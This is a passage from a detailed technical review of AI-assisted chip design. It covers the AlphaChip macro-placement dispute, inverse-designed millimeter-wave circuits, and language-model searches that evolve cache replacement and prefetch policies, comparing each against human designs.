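| 1 | +0.1% | −4.0% | +0.3% |
| 2 | −16.3% | −12.1% | −6.1% |
| 3 | −0.2% | −2.8% | +0.3% |
| 4 | −0.5% | +1.8% | −2.3% |
| 5 | −0.6% | +1.5% | −3.7% |

The paper treats timing and congestion as limits to meet, and both AlphaChip's and the engineers' layouts met them. AlphaChip's slowest signal was closer to its deadline than the engineers' on all five blocks. AlphaChip dominates the engineers' layout on area, power and wirelength together only for block 2. The paper's phrase "superior or comparable" fairly summarizes these numbers, but "superhuman" overstates them.

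Google's software baselines did worse than AlphaChip. RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components apart as if they were electric charges, missed the timing or congestion limits on three of the five blocks. The other baseline was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps those that help. It also keeps some that hurt, less often as the run goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck early. For *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) ran 128 versions of annealing on each block. The best of them averaged 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip. These were proxy figures, with no final power or timing results for annealing.

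Google has since put AlphaChip layouts into real chips. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) count 10 layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation, and 7 in Google's Axion processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the wirelength advantage over Google's engineers grew with each of those TPU generations, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. For the earlier TPU v4, CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement* reports that AlphaChip finished in 24 hours, compared with six to eight weeks for an engineer, and its wires were 3% shorter, but its layout broke the factory's design rules in 23 more places.

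AlphaChip chose only the positions of large components in some blocks of these chips. People designed the architecture and the circuits, and other software placed the cells and drew the wires. The wirelength figures don't measure how much AlphaChip improved the speed or efficiency of the finished TPUs.

### The comparison by Kahng's group

Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, which also developed RePlAce, has run the most thorough outside test. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaChip and its rivals on three open-source designs, each in three manufacturing processes. For the first version, in 2023, they trained AlphaChip from scratch. The expanded version, accepted by a journal in December 2025, also uses the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024. They used a commercial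 tool to complete every layout, including the wiring, and to calculate the final figures.

A commercial placer from Cadence, a maker of chip design software, had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. Simulated annealing beat pre-trained AlphaChip on wirelength in seven cases and on AlphaChip's own proxy cost in six, although AlphaChip had the better total timing in most cases. On the two larger designs, layouts by human experts had better area, wirelength, power and timing than AlphaChip's in five of six cases.

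These are the results for BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, in a 45-nanometer process:

| Method | Wire (meters) | Power (milliwatts) | Slowest signal late by (picoseconds) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4,569 | 230 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | 230 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4,485 | 191 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's placer | 23.1 | 4,429 | 144 | 2.64 |
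| Human experts | 25.9 | 4,470 | 97 | – |

The CPU-hours count each graphics processor as ten CPUs and leave out Google's pre-training. The experts took less than 12 hours per design. AlphaChip did better on the smaller Ariane processor. In the same 45-nanometer process, the slowest signal in its layout was 88 picoseconds late, the same as in the human layout and less than with annealing (126) or Cadence's placer (154).

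Cheng and colleagues also used the one test circuit Google had published, a 7-nanometer version of Ariane. Their AlphaChip runs reached a better proxy cost than Google's own reference run, which is good evidence that they had set the system up correctly. Annealing still produced 14% less wirelength. When the group joined four copies of the circuit into one with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed when trained from scratch. The pre-trained version succeeded after 189 hours, but annealing took 10 hours and used 12% less wire.

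The proxy cost may be part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 good AlphaChip layouts of one design by proxy cost and by final results. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and only 0.05 for the slowest signal. Simulated annealing uses the same proxy, so its better proxy scores don't guarantee a better chip either. Goldie and colleagues respond that machine learning often relies on loosely related proxies, and that Nvidia's researchers used similar costs in AutoDMP and found that they tracked the final results.

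### Missing data and a disputed head start

Markov, who made the case against AlphaChip in a 2023 preprint, *The False Dawn*, has focused on what Google left out. His *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) objects that the *Nature* paper gave results for only five secret blocks and didn't disclose the number or sizes of their macros. Google released code seven months after publication, but without its annealing program. It has never released the TPU blocks, so outsiders can't rerun the central comparison. Patrick Madden, another placement researcher, complained to Communications of the ACM that companies can test secret methods on public benchmarks and share the results, but Google had been reluctant to do so.

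Goldie and colleagues answer that all the code for the learning method is public and that another Google team reproduced the results before the release. Two supporting functions are available only as compiled programs, which people can run but can't read. Goldie's group also complains that Kahng's group ignored or refused more than ten requests for the exact circuits behind its 2023 results. Kahng's group has since published its code and data, except for what one manufacturer's confidentiality rules prevent it from sharing.

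Another objection was that AlphaChip may have had a head start, because Google's process first used rough cell positions from a commercial tool to balance the sizes of the clusters. In 2023, Kahng's group found that this information could shorten the final wires by up to 10%, but the advantage disappeared when the group repeated the test with newer code and longer training. Google also found no benefit when it tested a TPU block, with a wirelength score of 5,176 with the positions and 5,133 without them. Both tests are small, but their results agree, so this objection now looks weak.

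### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues wrote their reply in November 2024, so it addresses the 2023 version of Kahng's study. They mainly objected that the study skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. The study also used 26 programs to collect training experience, compared with Google's 512, and 8 graphics processors, compared with Google's 16. It stopped some runs before the system had finished learning, and its 45- and 12-nanometer processes were much older than those used for TPUs.

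The 2025 version addresses most of these objections. It adds Google's pre-trained model and 7-nanometer designs, and allows twice the suggested training time. It uses 256 collecting programs, still half of Google's number, and 8 graphics processors, as before. Cheng and colleagues cite a later Google paper that recommends a setup with 8 and describes extra collectors as a way to speed up training. AlphaChip still lost most of the comparisons, so the missing pre-training can't explain the original result.

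Goldie and colleagues also objected that the commercial software was newer than AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran Cadence's 2019 version on the 7-nanometer Ariane design. The resulting wires were 4% longer than with the 2021 version but still 13% shorter than with pre-trained AlphaChip.

In May 2020, Google ran its own blind comparison with commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. For each block, the engineer responsible ranked unlabeled layouts by their final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also came first more often than the human experts did. The test was well designed, but Google hasn't named the tools or published the layouts. According to Goldie and colleagues, the software licenses forbid public comparisons.

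### *Nature*'s investigation

*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023, warning readers that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. A commentary that had introduced the paper in the same issue was retracted by its author. In April 2024, after a second round of peer review, a *Nature* editor told Google's team that there was "little that actually needs correcting". That September, the journal removed the note and published an addendum with a result for one more secret TPU block, which Markov dismissed as failing to address the main concerns.

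The argument has also been personal. Markov's article repeats allegations of fraud from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and cite a court filing in which a Google investigator declared that the employee had admitted having no evidence of fraud. They also point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he had co-written an unpublished Google study that his article presents as a separate evaluation. That study found that annealing beat AlphaChip, but Google refused to publish it because an internal committee judged that its experiments didn't support its conclusions.

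*Nature* let the paper stand, but that doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative. On public designs, the evidence now clearly favors conventional tools for wirelength and compute use, and is mixed for timing. For TPU blocks, the question is open. AlphaChip may do better there because it was trained on similar circuits, and Google chose to manufacture chips with AlphaChip's layouts, which suggests that they were at least competitive with its engineers' work. Running the improved annealing program and a current commercial placer on those blocks would do much to answer the question, but only Google can arrange that.

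### VeoPlace and the newer learned methods

Newer research often combines AI with conventional placement software. *See it to Place it* (Uchendu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes VeoPlace, a system from Harvard and Google DeepMind in which a vision-language model, an AI that handles both images and text, guides the placement software. Two of the VeoPlace researchers also worked on AlphaChip.

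The model, usually a version of Google's Gemini, receives pictures of earlier layouts with their coordinates and scores, and suggests a region for each of up to 256 macros. DREAMPlace, a conventional program that moves all the components at once to reduce wirelength and crowding, then produces the layout. VeoPlace adds a penalty to DREAMPlace's formula that grows with the square of each macro's distance from its suggested position. The penalty has a small weight, so DREAMPlace can override a bad suggestion. Each round produces eight layouts with guidance and eight without, and the model receives a selection of the results before making its next suggestions. A full run produces 2,000 layouts and uses 125 Gemini calls, which cost about $7 in total.

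On eight large circuits from a 2015 design contest, VeoPlace reduced the estimated wirelength by 0.5 to 4.4%, with an average of about 1.7%, compared with DREAMPlace alone. Both methods got 2,000 attempts, so the gain doesn't come from extra attempts. Uchendu and colleagues tested whether the model's advice mattered by replacing it with random regions, and separately by pulling each new layout toward the best one so far. Both substitutes did worse on all eight circuits, even with 4,000 attempts.

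It is less clear whether the model needs the pictures. In *Rethinking Chip Design with AI That Can "See"* (John, 2026), a Harvard article about the project, Uchendu credits the results to "actual spatial reasoning". But when the team removed the pictures or attached them to the wrong layouts, VeoPlace still beat DREAMPlace on every circuit, and the results changed by less than 0.8%. The model can apparently get most of the information it needs from the coordinates and scores.

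VeoPlace's gains were largest when it was combined with ChiPFormer, a weaker placer that learns from existing layouts. It improved ChiPFormer's results on nine of ten test circuits, by up to 32%. On the tenth, adaptec1, which the team had used to develop its prompt, the result was 12% worse.

The same paper contains some poor results for purely learned placers. On the contest circuits, the published wirelengths of two reinforcement-learning systems, MaskPlace and MaskRegulate, are 1.35 to 2.45 times those of the current DREAMPlace. Differences in setup may explain some of this gap, because the published figures for an older DREAMPlace are also far behind those of the current version. In a fairer test, which put several placers through an identical process on four processor designs, LaMPlace, which learns to predict a layout's final quality, needed 18 to 39% more wire than DREAMPlace.

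In that test, which included the final wiring, VeoPlace used 1 to 3% less wire than DREAMPlace on three designs and about 1% more on the fourth. Power differed by less than 1% in either direction. All the figures come from design software using an old 45-nanometer process. The test also left out Cadence's placer, which produced the shortest wiring in nearly all of the comparisons by Kahng's group.

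## Radio chips designed without human templates

AlphaChip and VeoPlace arrange components that people have already designed, and they score wires mostly by length. In a radio chip, the metal is a component too, and its shape largely determines what the circuit does. Groups at Princeton and the University of Southern California (USC) have let software draw that metal from scratch. They have measured the manufactured chips, so the evidence is better than for most AI-designed hardware, although the comparisons with human designs are less thorough.

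### Why radio circuits are hard to design

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. A wire on such a chip stops behaving like a simple connection once it is a noticeable fraction of a wavelength long. The wavelength is

λ = c / (f × √ε)

where c is the speed of light, f is the frequency, and ε describes how much the surrounding material slows the wave. For the glass insulation in a chip, ε is about 4. At 3 GHz the wavelength there is 50 millimeters, and a line 0.6 millimeters long is little more than a connection. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 2.5 millimeters, so the same line spans about a quarter of it. If an engineer grounds the far end of a quarter-wavelength line, the near end behaves as if it were connected to nothing. Pieces of metal also affect their neighbors without touching them, through electric and magnetic fields.

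Engineers describe a metal structure by its S-parameters, which compare the waves leaving each connection point, or port, with the waves entering. S₂₁ is the wave leaving port 2 divided by the wave entering port 1, and S₁₁ is the fraction of that entering wave reflected back out of port 1. Squaring the size of S₂₁ gives the share of the power that gets through, so if S₂₁ is 0.9, 81% of the power gets through.

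The transistors in a power amplifier, which drives the antenna, deliver the most power into one particular electrical load, and the antenna is usually a different load. A matching network, a carefully shaped metal structure between the transistors and the antenna, converts the antenna's load into the one the transistors need. A network that works well at 40 GHz may work badly at 80 GHz, where every piece of metal is twice as long relative to the wavelength.

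*AI-Enabled Design of mm-Wave & Sub-THz Frequency Chips with Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2025), a Princeton thesis, describes how engineers usually design these chips. They pick a general architecture, choose and adjust a circuit for each amplifier stage, then match the stages to each other by trying ranges of dimensions. This takes from a few weeks to several months. Testing each new shape requires a slow electromagnetic simulation that solves Maxwell's equations for the whole structure, so engineers start from familiar shapes, such as spirals and straight lines, and vary a few dimensions. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, argues that there is "no reason to believe" such designs come close to the best possible.

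### How the Princeton software draws a circuit

Sengupta's group uses inverse design, which starts from the wanted behavior and searches for a shape that produces it. The software divides the available area into a grid of pixels, each either metal or empty. A grid of 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible layouts, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. A computer checking a billion layouts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in 10⁵⁰ of them. By comparison, a spiral with five adjustable dimensions and 20 settings for each has 3.2 million versions. Most of the pixel layouts are useless, but the useful ones need not resemble anything an engineer has drawn.

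The group's surrogate model is a convolutional neural network, a type developed for images. It predicts the S-parameters from the pattern of pixels. Simulating the training examples takes a lot of computation, but the group can then reuse the network for other circuits made in the same process.

The designer next specifies the S-parameters the circuit should have across its frequency band. A search program changes pixels, asks the network for the predicted response and keeps the changes that reduce the mismatch. One common measure of mismatch is the sum of squared errors:

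E = Σ (wanted response − predicted response)²

Suppose a designer wants S₂₁ to be 0.9 at three frequencies. A layout that reaches 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 has a mismatch of 0 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. One that reaches 0.8 at all three has a mismatch of 0.03, so the search ranks it higher, although its highest value is lower. The group then runs the full simulation on the winning layout and, if the simulation confirms the result, sends the chip to be made.

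In later work, software did more of the design. *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits*, by Karahan, Liu and Sengupta, extended the method to structures with several ports, which amplifiers need when they combine the output of several transistors. In *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), a reinforcement-learning program also chooses the circuit's topology (which parts connect to which) and component values before inverse design designs the metal structures. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* describes engineers as still setting the architecture and topology. That description fits the 2023 amplifier, whose output matching network was designed by software, better than it fits the 2025 system, though people decided what the chip should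 do in both cases.

### What the Princeton amplifier achieved

The 2023 amplifier produces between 16.7 and 19.5 dBm at full power from 30 to 94 GHz. The unit dBm is a logarithmic measure of power relative to one milliwatt, so this is about 47 to 89 milliwatts. The band is 64 GHz wide around a center of 62 GHz, a relative bandwidth of 103%. Over that band the power-added efficiency is 16 to 24.7%. This is the radio power the amplifier adds, as a share of the electrical power it draws:

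PAE = (P_out − P_in) / P_supply

All of these figures were measured on a manufactured chip. The bandwidth is the most impressive, because an amplifier that covers 30 to 94 GHz could replace several narrower ones. Distributed amplifiers, a conventional design that passes the signal along a chain of small transistors, can cover as wide a range in silicon but are usually less efficient. Engineers have built more efficient silicon amplifiers, exceeding 40% in a narrow band around 28 GHz, and others with much higher output power by combining many transistors. The Princeton chip's advantage is therefore its combination of bandwidth, power and efficiency.

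Part of this trade-off comes from physics, so no search can remove it. If a load behaves like a resistor R and a capacitor C side by side, any matching network that wastes no power obeys the Bode–Fano limit:

∫ ln(1/|S₁₁|) dω ≤ π / (R × C)

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, and the integral adds up the quality of the match over all frequencies. Because this total is limited, a designer can get an excellent match over a narrow band or a mediocre one over a wide band. With a load of 25 ohms and 0.4 picofarads, for example, every lossless network for 30 to 94 GHz reflects at least 21% of the power somewhere in the band. Over a band only 4 GHz wide, the reflection can be close to zero. An AI system can get closer to the limit than people have, but it can't exceed it.

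Sengupta made a broader claim in an article for IEEE Spectrum's *July 2026 Issue* (2026). According to Toohey's summary in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (2026), the group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The 2023 measurements support this only if "best" means best among amplifiers with a similar bandwidth. The group's newer chips, including the amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz in *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*, may be stronger. Electronics For You reports more cautiously that the layouts matched experienced engineers' designs and sometimes outperformed them.

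The gain in design speed is easier to accept. Toohey reports that the group's latest system produces a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a layout remains.

Other researchers have used the same approach for larger amplifiers. A Doherty amplifier uses one transistor for weak signals and adds a second for the peaks, which keeps it efficient as the signal varies. The combiner, the metal that joins the two transistors, has three ports and has to work whether one transistor is on or both are. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes two working prototypes whose combiners were designed by a neural network and an evolutionary search. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports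 a measured output of 44 dBm, or about 25 watts, from a similar design. This is about 280 times the Princeton amplifier's best output, mostly because the transistors are gallium nitride, which withstands far higher voltages than the silicon-germanium that Princeton used.

### USC's search without a neural network

Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at USC don't use a neural network. Their program starts from a simple structure, such as a spiral, and adds or removes pixels of metal at random. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improved. Chenna rejected machine learning because generating enough training data would take decades, according to the USC article *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026). The pixels can occupy up to seven metal layers, whereas the earlier Princeton work used one.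 Chenna counts 10³²⁴ possible layouts for a single component, which corresponds to roughly 1,076 pixels.

A search of this kind can't guarantee the best possible design, although Gruet writes that the program runs until it finds one. If the program keeps only changes that improve the design, it stops at a layout that no single change would improve, even though a much better one may be several changes away. It also tests only a small fraction of the possible layouts. If a run lasts three days and tries 5,000 layouts one after another, each simulation can take no more than about 52 seconds.

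*Inverse Design of Multilayered Pixelated mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* describes amplifiers for the W band, 75 to 110 GHz. The software generated their whole core layout, including the transistors, in a few days, and Tower Semiconductor made the chips in a standard process. According to Gruet, USC's amplifiers exceeded 30% efficiency at the frequencies that car radars use, and the paper on them won the best paper award at a leading radio-chip conference in 2025. Human-designed silicon amplifiers at those frequencies have mostly stayed below 30%, so USC's efficiency result is stronger than Princeton's, though it covers a narrower range of frequencies. It could be a record, but confirming that would require comparing it with the best human-designed amplifier at the same frequency, output power and chip area.

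USC has also made filters for receivers and a low-noise amplifier, which strengthens weak incoming signals. Gruet reports that the amplifier reaches levels that conventional methods have not, but gives no noise or gain figures.

Whether this counts as AI depends on the definition. The program learns nothing from one design to the next, and Gruet's article distinguishes these chips from "AI chips", but the program does find shapes that nobody supplied. This kind of search has a long history. In the 2000s, NASA used evolutionary search to design a small antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three satellites. NASA's program generated bent-wire antennas, simulated each one and bred the best. The result looked like an unfolded paper clip. On a model of the satellite, a pair of antennas from the first round reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional antennas that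 a contractor designed. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the team revised the requirements and evolved a new antenna in about a month. The satellites launched in March 2006 with the evolved design, which worked.

### The components "500 times smaller"

A result from August 2026 is easy to confuse with this work. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reported that scientists had used an AI algorithm to shrink chip components by up to 500 times, but these were photonic components, which guide light instead of radio signals or electric currents. They were wavelength splitters, mode sorters (which separate light by the pattern it forms in its channel) and mirrors, each a few micrometers long.

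The factor of 500 describes only size, not how much light the components lose or how well they separate signals. It also depends on which earlier design is used for comparison. A wavelength splitter a few micrometers across is far smaller than a textbook one, but not far smaller than the inverse-designed splitter, 2.8 micrometers on a side, that a Stanford group built in 2015.

### Layouts that nobody can explain

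Designers often can't explain why these circuits work. Chenna told Gruet that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work", and Hashemi, after nearly 30 years in the field, gave the same answer. Maxwell's equations describe the fields around any piece of metal, and a simulator can display them, but the designers lack a simple rule for predicting the effect of a change without running the simulator again.

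Measuring an amplifier's efficiency is enough to establish a performance record, even if no one can explain the amplifier's shape. A company that wants to sell a million of them needs to know more, because the measurement covers only the chips, temperatures and signals tested.

An evolved circuit can depend on the quirks of the particular chip it was tested on, as an experiment from the 1990s showed. Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on an FPGA to tell two tones apart, and scored every candidate on the physical chip. The winning circuit was remarkably small and had no clock. Some of its cells had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit worked badly when Thompson disabled them. It also became unreliable at other temperatures and on other chips of the same model.

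The Princeton and USC programs are less exposed to this problem because they score layouts in a simulator, which has no such quirks. Their designs can instead exploit the simulator's errors, and a surrogate model's errors are larger than a full simulator's. *A D-Band InP Power Amplifier Featuring Fully AI-Generated Passive Networks* reports that its surrogate predicts S-parameters at 130 GHz to within 0.5 decibels. An error of that size is about 12% of the power, enough to rank the worse of two good matching networks above the better one.

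Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026), in *K-TRAIL*, showed that adding a single metal pixel to a layout can change S₂₁ substantially. Neural networks tend to smooth over such jumps, because they estimate a new layout's response from similar layouts in their training data. K-TRAIL therefore brings the real simulator back into the search. A diffusion model develops several layouts at once, and at a few points along the way the simulator tests them all. The program then shifts each layout x by

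ρ × K × (y − z)

where y is the wanted response, z is the simulated one, and ρ sets the strength of the correction. K is a matrix that the program estimates from the group of layouts. If the layouts with more metal in one corner let more signal through, and the target calls for more signal, the correction adds metal there. With 20 layouts and corrections at 10 steps, this takes 200 simulations, plus 20 to check the final layouts.

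A design that is sensitive to a change in one pixel can still produce consistent chips, because a pixel is usually much larger than the error in the position of a metal edge. The weak points are where two pixels touch only at a corner, since a small manufacturing error can join or separate them. A wide bandwidth also makes a circuit more tolerant of manufacturing variation. A 1% shift in response at 60 GHz is 0.6 GHz, which hardly matters to an amplifier that works from 30 to 94 GHz but could push a narrow filter off its channel.

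Designers can include variation in the score. Instead of asking how a layout x performs under ideal conditions, the search can use its worst result over a set of conditions c:

score(x) = min over c of performance(x, c)

Simulating a design at three metal widths and three temperatures means covering nine conditions, with up to nine times as many simulations. *Fully Automatically Synthesized mm-Wave Low-Noise Amplifiers for 5G/6G Applications* (2025) accounts for variation in manufacture, voltage and temperature in its automated design of 28 GHz amplifiers. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* goes further and presents tolerance of small manufacturing variations as a benefit of inverse design. That can be true of a particular device, but K-TRAIL's single pixel shows that it isn't true of pixel layouts in general.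 Measuring many chips from several wafers would settle it for a given design.

Pixel layouts are harder to debug than conventional circuits. If a conventional matching network comes back tuned 3% too high, an engineer knows that a slightly longer line will lower it. A pixel layout has no line to lengthen, so the engineer has to work out which assumption in the simulation was wrong, correct it and run the search again. A failed chip can cause months of delay either way, but with a familiar circuit the measurements often point to the fault. Electronics For You reports that Sengupta's group has added a mode that produces more conventional-looking layouts, which are easier to analyze and debug but perform somewhat worse.

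Language-model agents can avoid the problem by building from familiar parts. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 use standard design tools to produce a transmitter for 240 to 251 GHz. The agent worked semi-autonomously on an oscillator, amplifiers, a frequency doubler, an antenna and the matching networks between them, all types that engineers already use. In simulation, the transmitter draws 361 milliwatts and delivers 3.2 to 4.3 milliwatts, an efficiency of about 1%. An engineer could test each block separately and would know what it should do.

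## Evolved cache, prefetch and branch prediction policies

The radio results lack a thorough comparison with the best human designs. Such a comparison is easier for processor policies, the rules a processor uses to manage its caches and guess what a program will do next. Researchers publish their best policies as code, so anyone can run old and new policies in the same simulator. AI systems have beaten several of the strongest human policies, though so far only in simulation and often by only about 1%.

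### Evicting, fetching ahead and guessing branches

A processor can execute several instructions per clock cycle but may wait hundreds of cycles for data from main memory. To reduce these waits, it keeps copies of some data in caches, small fast memories on the chip, usually at three levels. Data moves in fixed-size pieces called lines. When a cache is full, its replacement policy decides which line to evict. Most research on replacement concerns the last-level cache, the largest one, because data missing from it has to come from main memory.

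Suppose a cache has room for three lines and a program loops over four, called A, B, C and D. The LRU rule evicts the line the program used least recently, and the MRU rule evicts the one it used most recently.

| Line needed | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRU | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MRU | – | – | – | – | hit | hit | – | hit | hit | – | hit | hit |

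Whether LRU or MRU is better depends on the program. LRU always evicts the line that the loop uses next, so it gets no hits, while MRU gets six. But if the program accesses A B C D E D E D E, LRU gets four hits and MRU gets none.

The ideal rule, which Laszlo Belady described in 1966, evicts the cache line whose next use is furthest in the future. A real processor has to estimate when that use will come. Mockingjay, a human-designed policy from 2022, learns how soon programs tend to reuse the lines that each instruction accesses, and evicts the line whose predicted next use is furthest away. The best policies already reach about 90% of the ideal rule's hit rate, according to Gupta and colleagues, so little room for improvement remains.

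A prefetcher fetches data before the program requests it. If a program has read addresses 1000, 1064 and 1128, the prefetcher might fetch 1192. A wrong guess wastes memory bandwidth and may push useful data out of the cache. Branch predictors, like the one in the Tokyo processor, guess the outcome of each decision point, such as whether a loop will repeat. If the guess is wrong, the processor has to discard the work it did based on it.

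Researchers have held championships for all three kinds of policy, using the same test programs and storage limits for every entry. The usual score is instructions per cycle (IPC), which is proportional to speed at a fixed clock rate.

### How ArchAgent rewrites a policy

For ArchAgent's search, Gupta's team prompted the language model to act as an expert architect and win the Cache Replacement Championship using no more than 48 kilobytes of storage. They tried starting from simple policies such as LRU, but chose Mockingjay's source code because the search progressed faster from it. They also chose 19 memory-heavy programs from the SPEC CPU2006 suite as tests.

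In each round, one of two Gemini 2.5 models edits the policy's C++ code. The ChampSim simulator then runs the new policy on up to 100 million instructions from each program, few enough to finish within an hour. The score is the geometric mean of the speedups over LRU:

S = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here rᵢ is the IPC of program i under the new policy divided by its IPC under LRU. A policy that makes one program 21% faster and leaves another unchanged scores 1.10. AlphaEvolve stores each policy with its score and builds later prompts around the high-scoring ones, while keeping some variety. The researchers ran the finished policy on a billion instructions per program.

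After 18 days, the search produced Policy31. One of its additions to Mockingjay is a small counter on each line that records up to three uses. The policy evicts the line with the highest value of

predicted time to reuse − bonus × number of uses

If the bonus is 2, a line with a predicted time of 9 and three uses gets a value of 3, so it stays in the cache longer than an unused line with a predicted time of 5. Policy31 also admits fewer new lines when the cache misses often. Together, these two changes account for 0.8% of the speedup in the test with prefetching.

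### ArchAgent's gains and the checking they needed

In a second test, the team replayed recordings of 11 programs from Google's data centers on four simulated cores. The winning policy, Policy62, took two days to produce. The table shows speedups over LRU.

| Test | Best human policy | ArchAgent |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC, no prefetching | 11.4% (Mockingjay) | 12.2% |
| SPEC, with prefetching | 7.0% (Mockingjay) | 8.0% |
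| Google, no prefetching | 3.0% (SHiP) | 6.1% |
| Google, with prefetching | 2.9% (SHiP) | 8.2% |

On SPEC, Policy31 is 0.7% faster than Mockingjay without prefetching and 0.9% faster with it. The lead on Google's programs is larger, at 5.3 percentage points with prefetching, but the baseline is weaker. Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than LRU there, which left SHiP, a policy from 2011, as the best human design. Neither Mockingjay nor SHiP had been tuned for these programs, and a human team that did this might close much of the gap. Policy62 resembles SHiP, although the search started from Mockingjay. It differs mainly in learning from every access instead of waiting for evictions, and in keeping different instructions' records separate.

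In both tests, the final runs were longer than those in the search but used the same programs, so they can't show whether the gains would carry over to other programs. Gupta and colleagues also had ArchAgent tune 13 constants in Policy31 separately for each SPEC program, which raised the lead over Mockingjay to about 2.4%. A real chip would need different settings for each program to get this gain.

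Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent worked three to five times as fast as the people who developed the earlier policies. The human times are the developers' own estimates. ArchAgent also started from Mockingjay's finished code, so its 18 days don't include the work of developing Mockingjay.

The Google search ran without human intervention, but the team still had to check the final candidates by hand because the models sometimes proposed policies that exceeded the storage limit or required unrealistic circuits. A program could penalize long policies by counting lines of code, but the team had no reliable way to calculate from the C++ how much storage a circuit would need. The automatic checks had also missed Policy12's lost writes.

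*CACHEFORGE* (Mhapsekar, Aslrousta and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains, but over older policies. The team used a language model to generate 10,687 replacement policies. On memory-intensive programs, their results were 10.15% ahead of LRU and 2.71% ahead of Hawkeye, Mockingjay's predecessor. The only human policies in the comparison were LRU and the entries in a 2017 championship. Because Mockingjay was not included, the comparison can't show that the generated policies beat every human policy.

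### A narrow win over a human champion

*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies a harder test to the system's second version, using the rules of the 2026 Data Prefetching Championship. The championship requires a prefetcher at each of the three cache levels, with storage limits of 32, 128 and 256 kilobytes, and scores entries on a held-out set of programs. Each candidate had to include a function that calculated how much storage the design used, and the system rejected any candidate over the limit. Language models checked that this function matched the rest of the code, and people checked the final design.

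Changing all three prefetchers at once didn't work well, because an improvement at one level could cancel a gain at another. The system therefore improved the first-level prefetcher, froze it, and moved on to the second and third before adjusting all three together. The search for the first-level prefetcher alone covered more than 12,000 candidates, and the whole project took about two months.

The final design was 3.8% faster than the organizers' baseline and 0.3% faster than BertiGO, the winning human design. Its lead came from single-core tests with limited memory bandwidth, where it beat the baseline by 4.6%, compared with 2.6% for BertiGO. On multi-core tests it was about 1.5% slower than BertiGO. Multi-core simulations take so long that the team added them only in the last stage of the search.

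This is the best evidence that an AI system has produced a record-setting policy, because the metric was fixed, the baseline was a current human champion and the final test included programs the search had not used. But the new design doesn't dominate BertiGO, and its 0.3% lead could easily disappear on a real processor. Gonzalez and colleagues also say that the design has "limited novelty" and mostly combines existing ideas.

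### Agentic Architect and the choice of starting point

A Carnegie Mellon team got larger gains in prefetching with much shorter searches. In *Agentic Architect*, Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite policies for 100 rounds, with one candidate per round. Each candidate had to include a list of its storage tables, and a hardware model estimated their area and power. The system rejected any design that exceeded a reference design's area or power by more than 30%. The searches for cache policies used 58 program recordings, and the final tests used 213, including all the Google recordings, which the searches had not used.

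| Evolved policy | Starting design | Best human rival | Lead on one core | Lead on four cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level prefetcher | AMPM | MLOP | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Second-level prefetcher | Simple stride prefetcher | SPP+PPF | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Replacement | LRU | Mockingjay | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Replacement | Mockingjay | Mockingjay | 0.55% | 0.44% |

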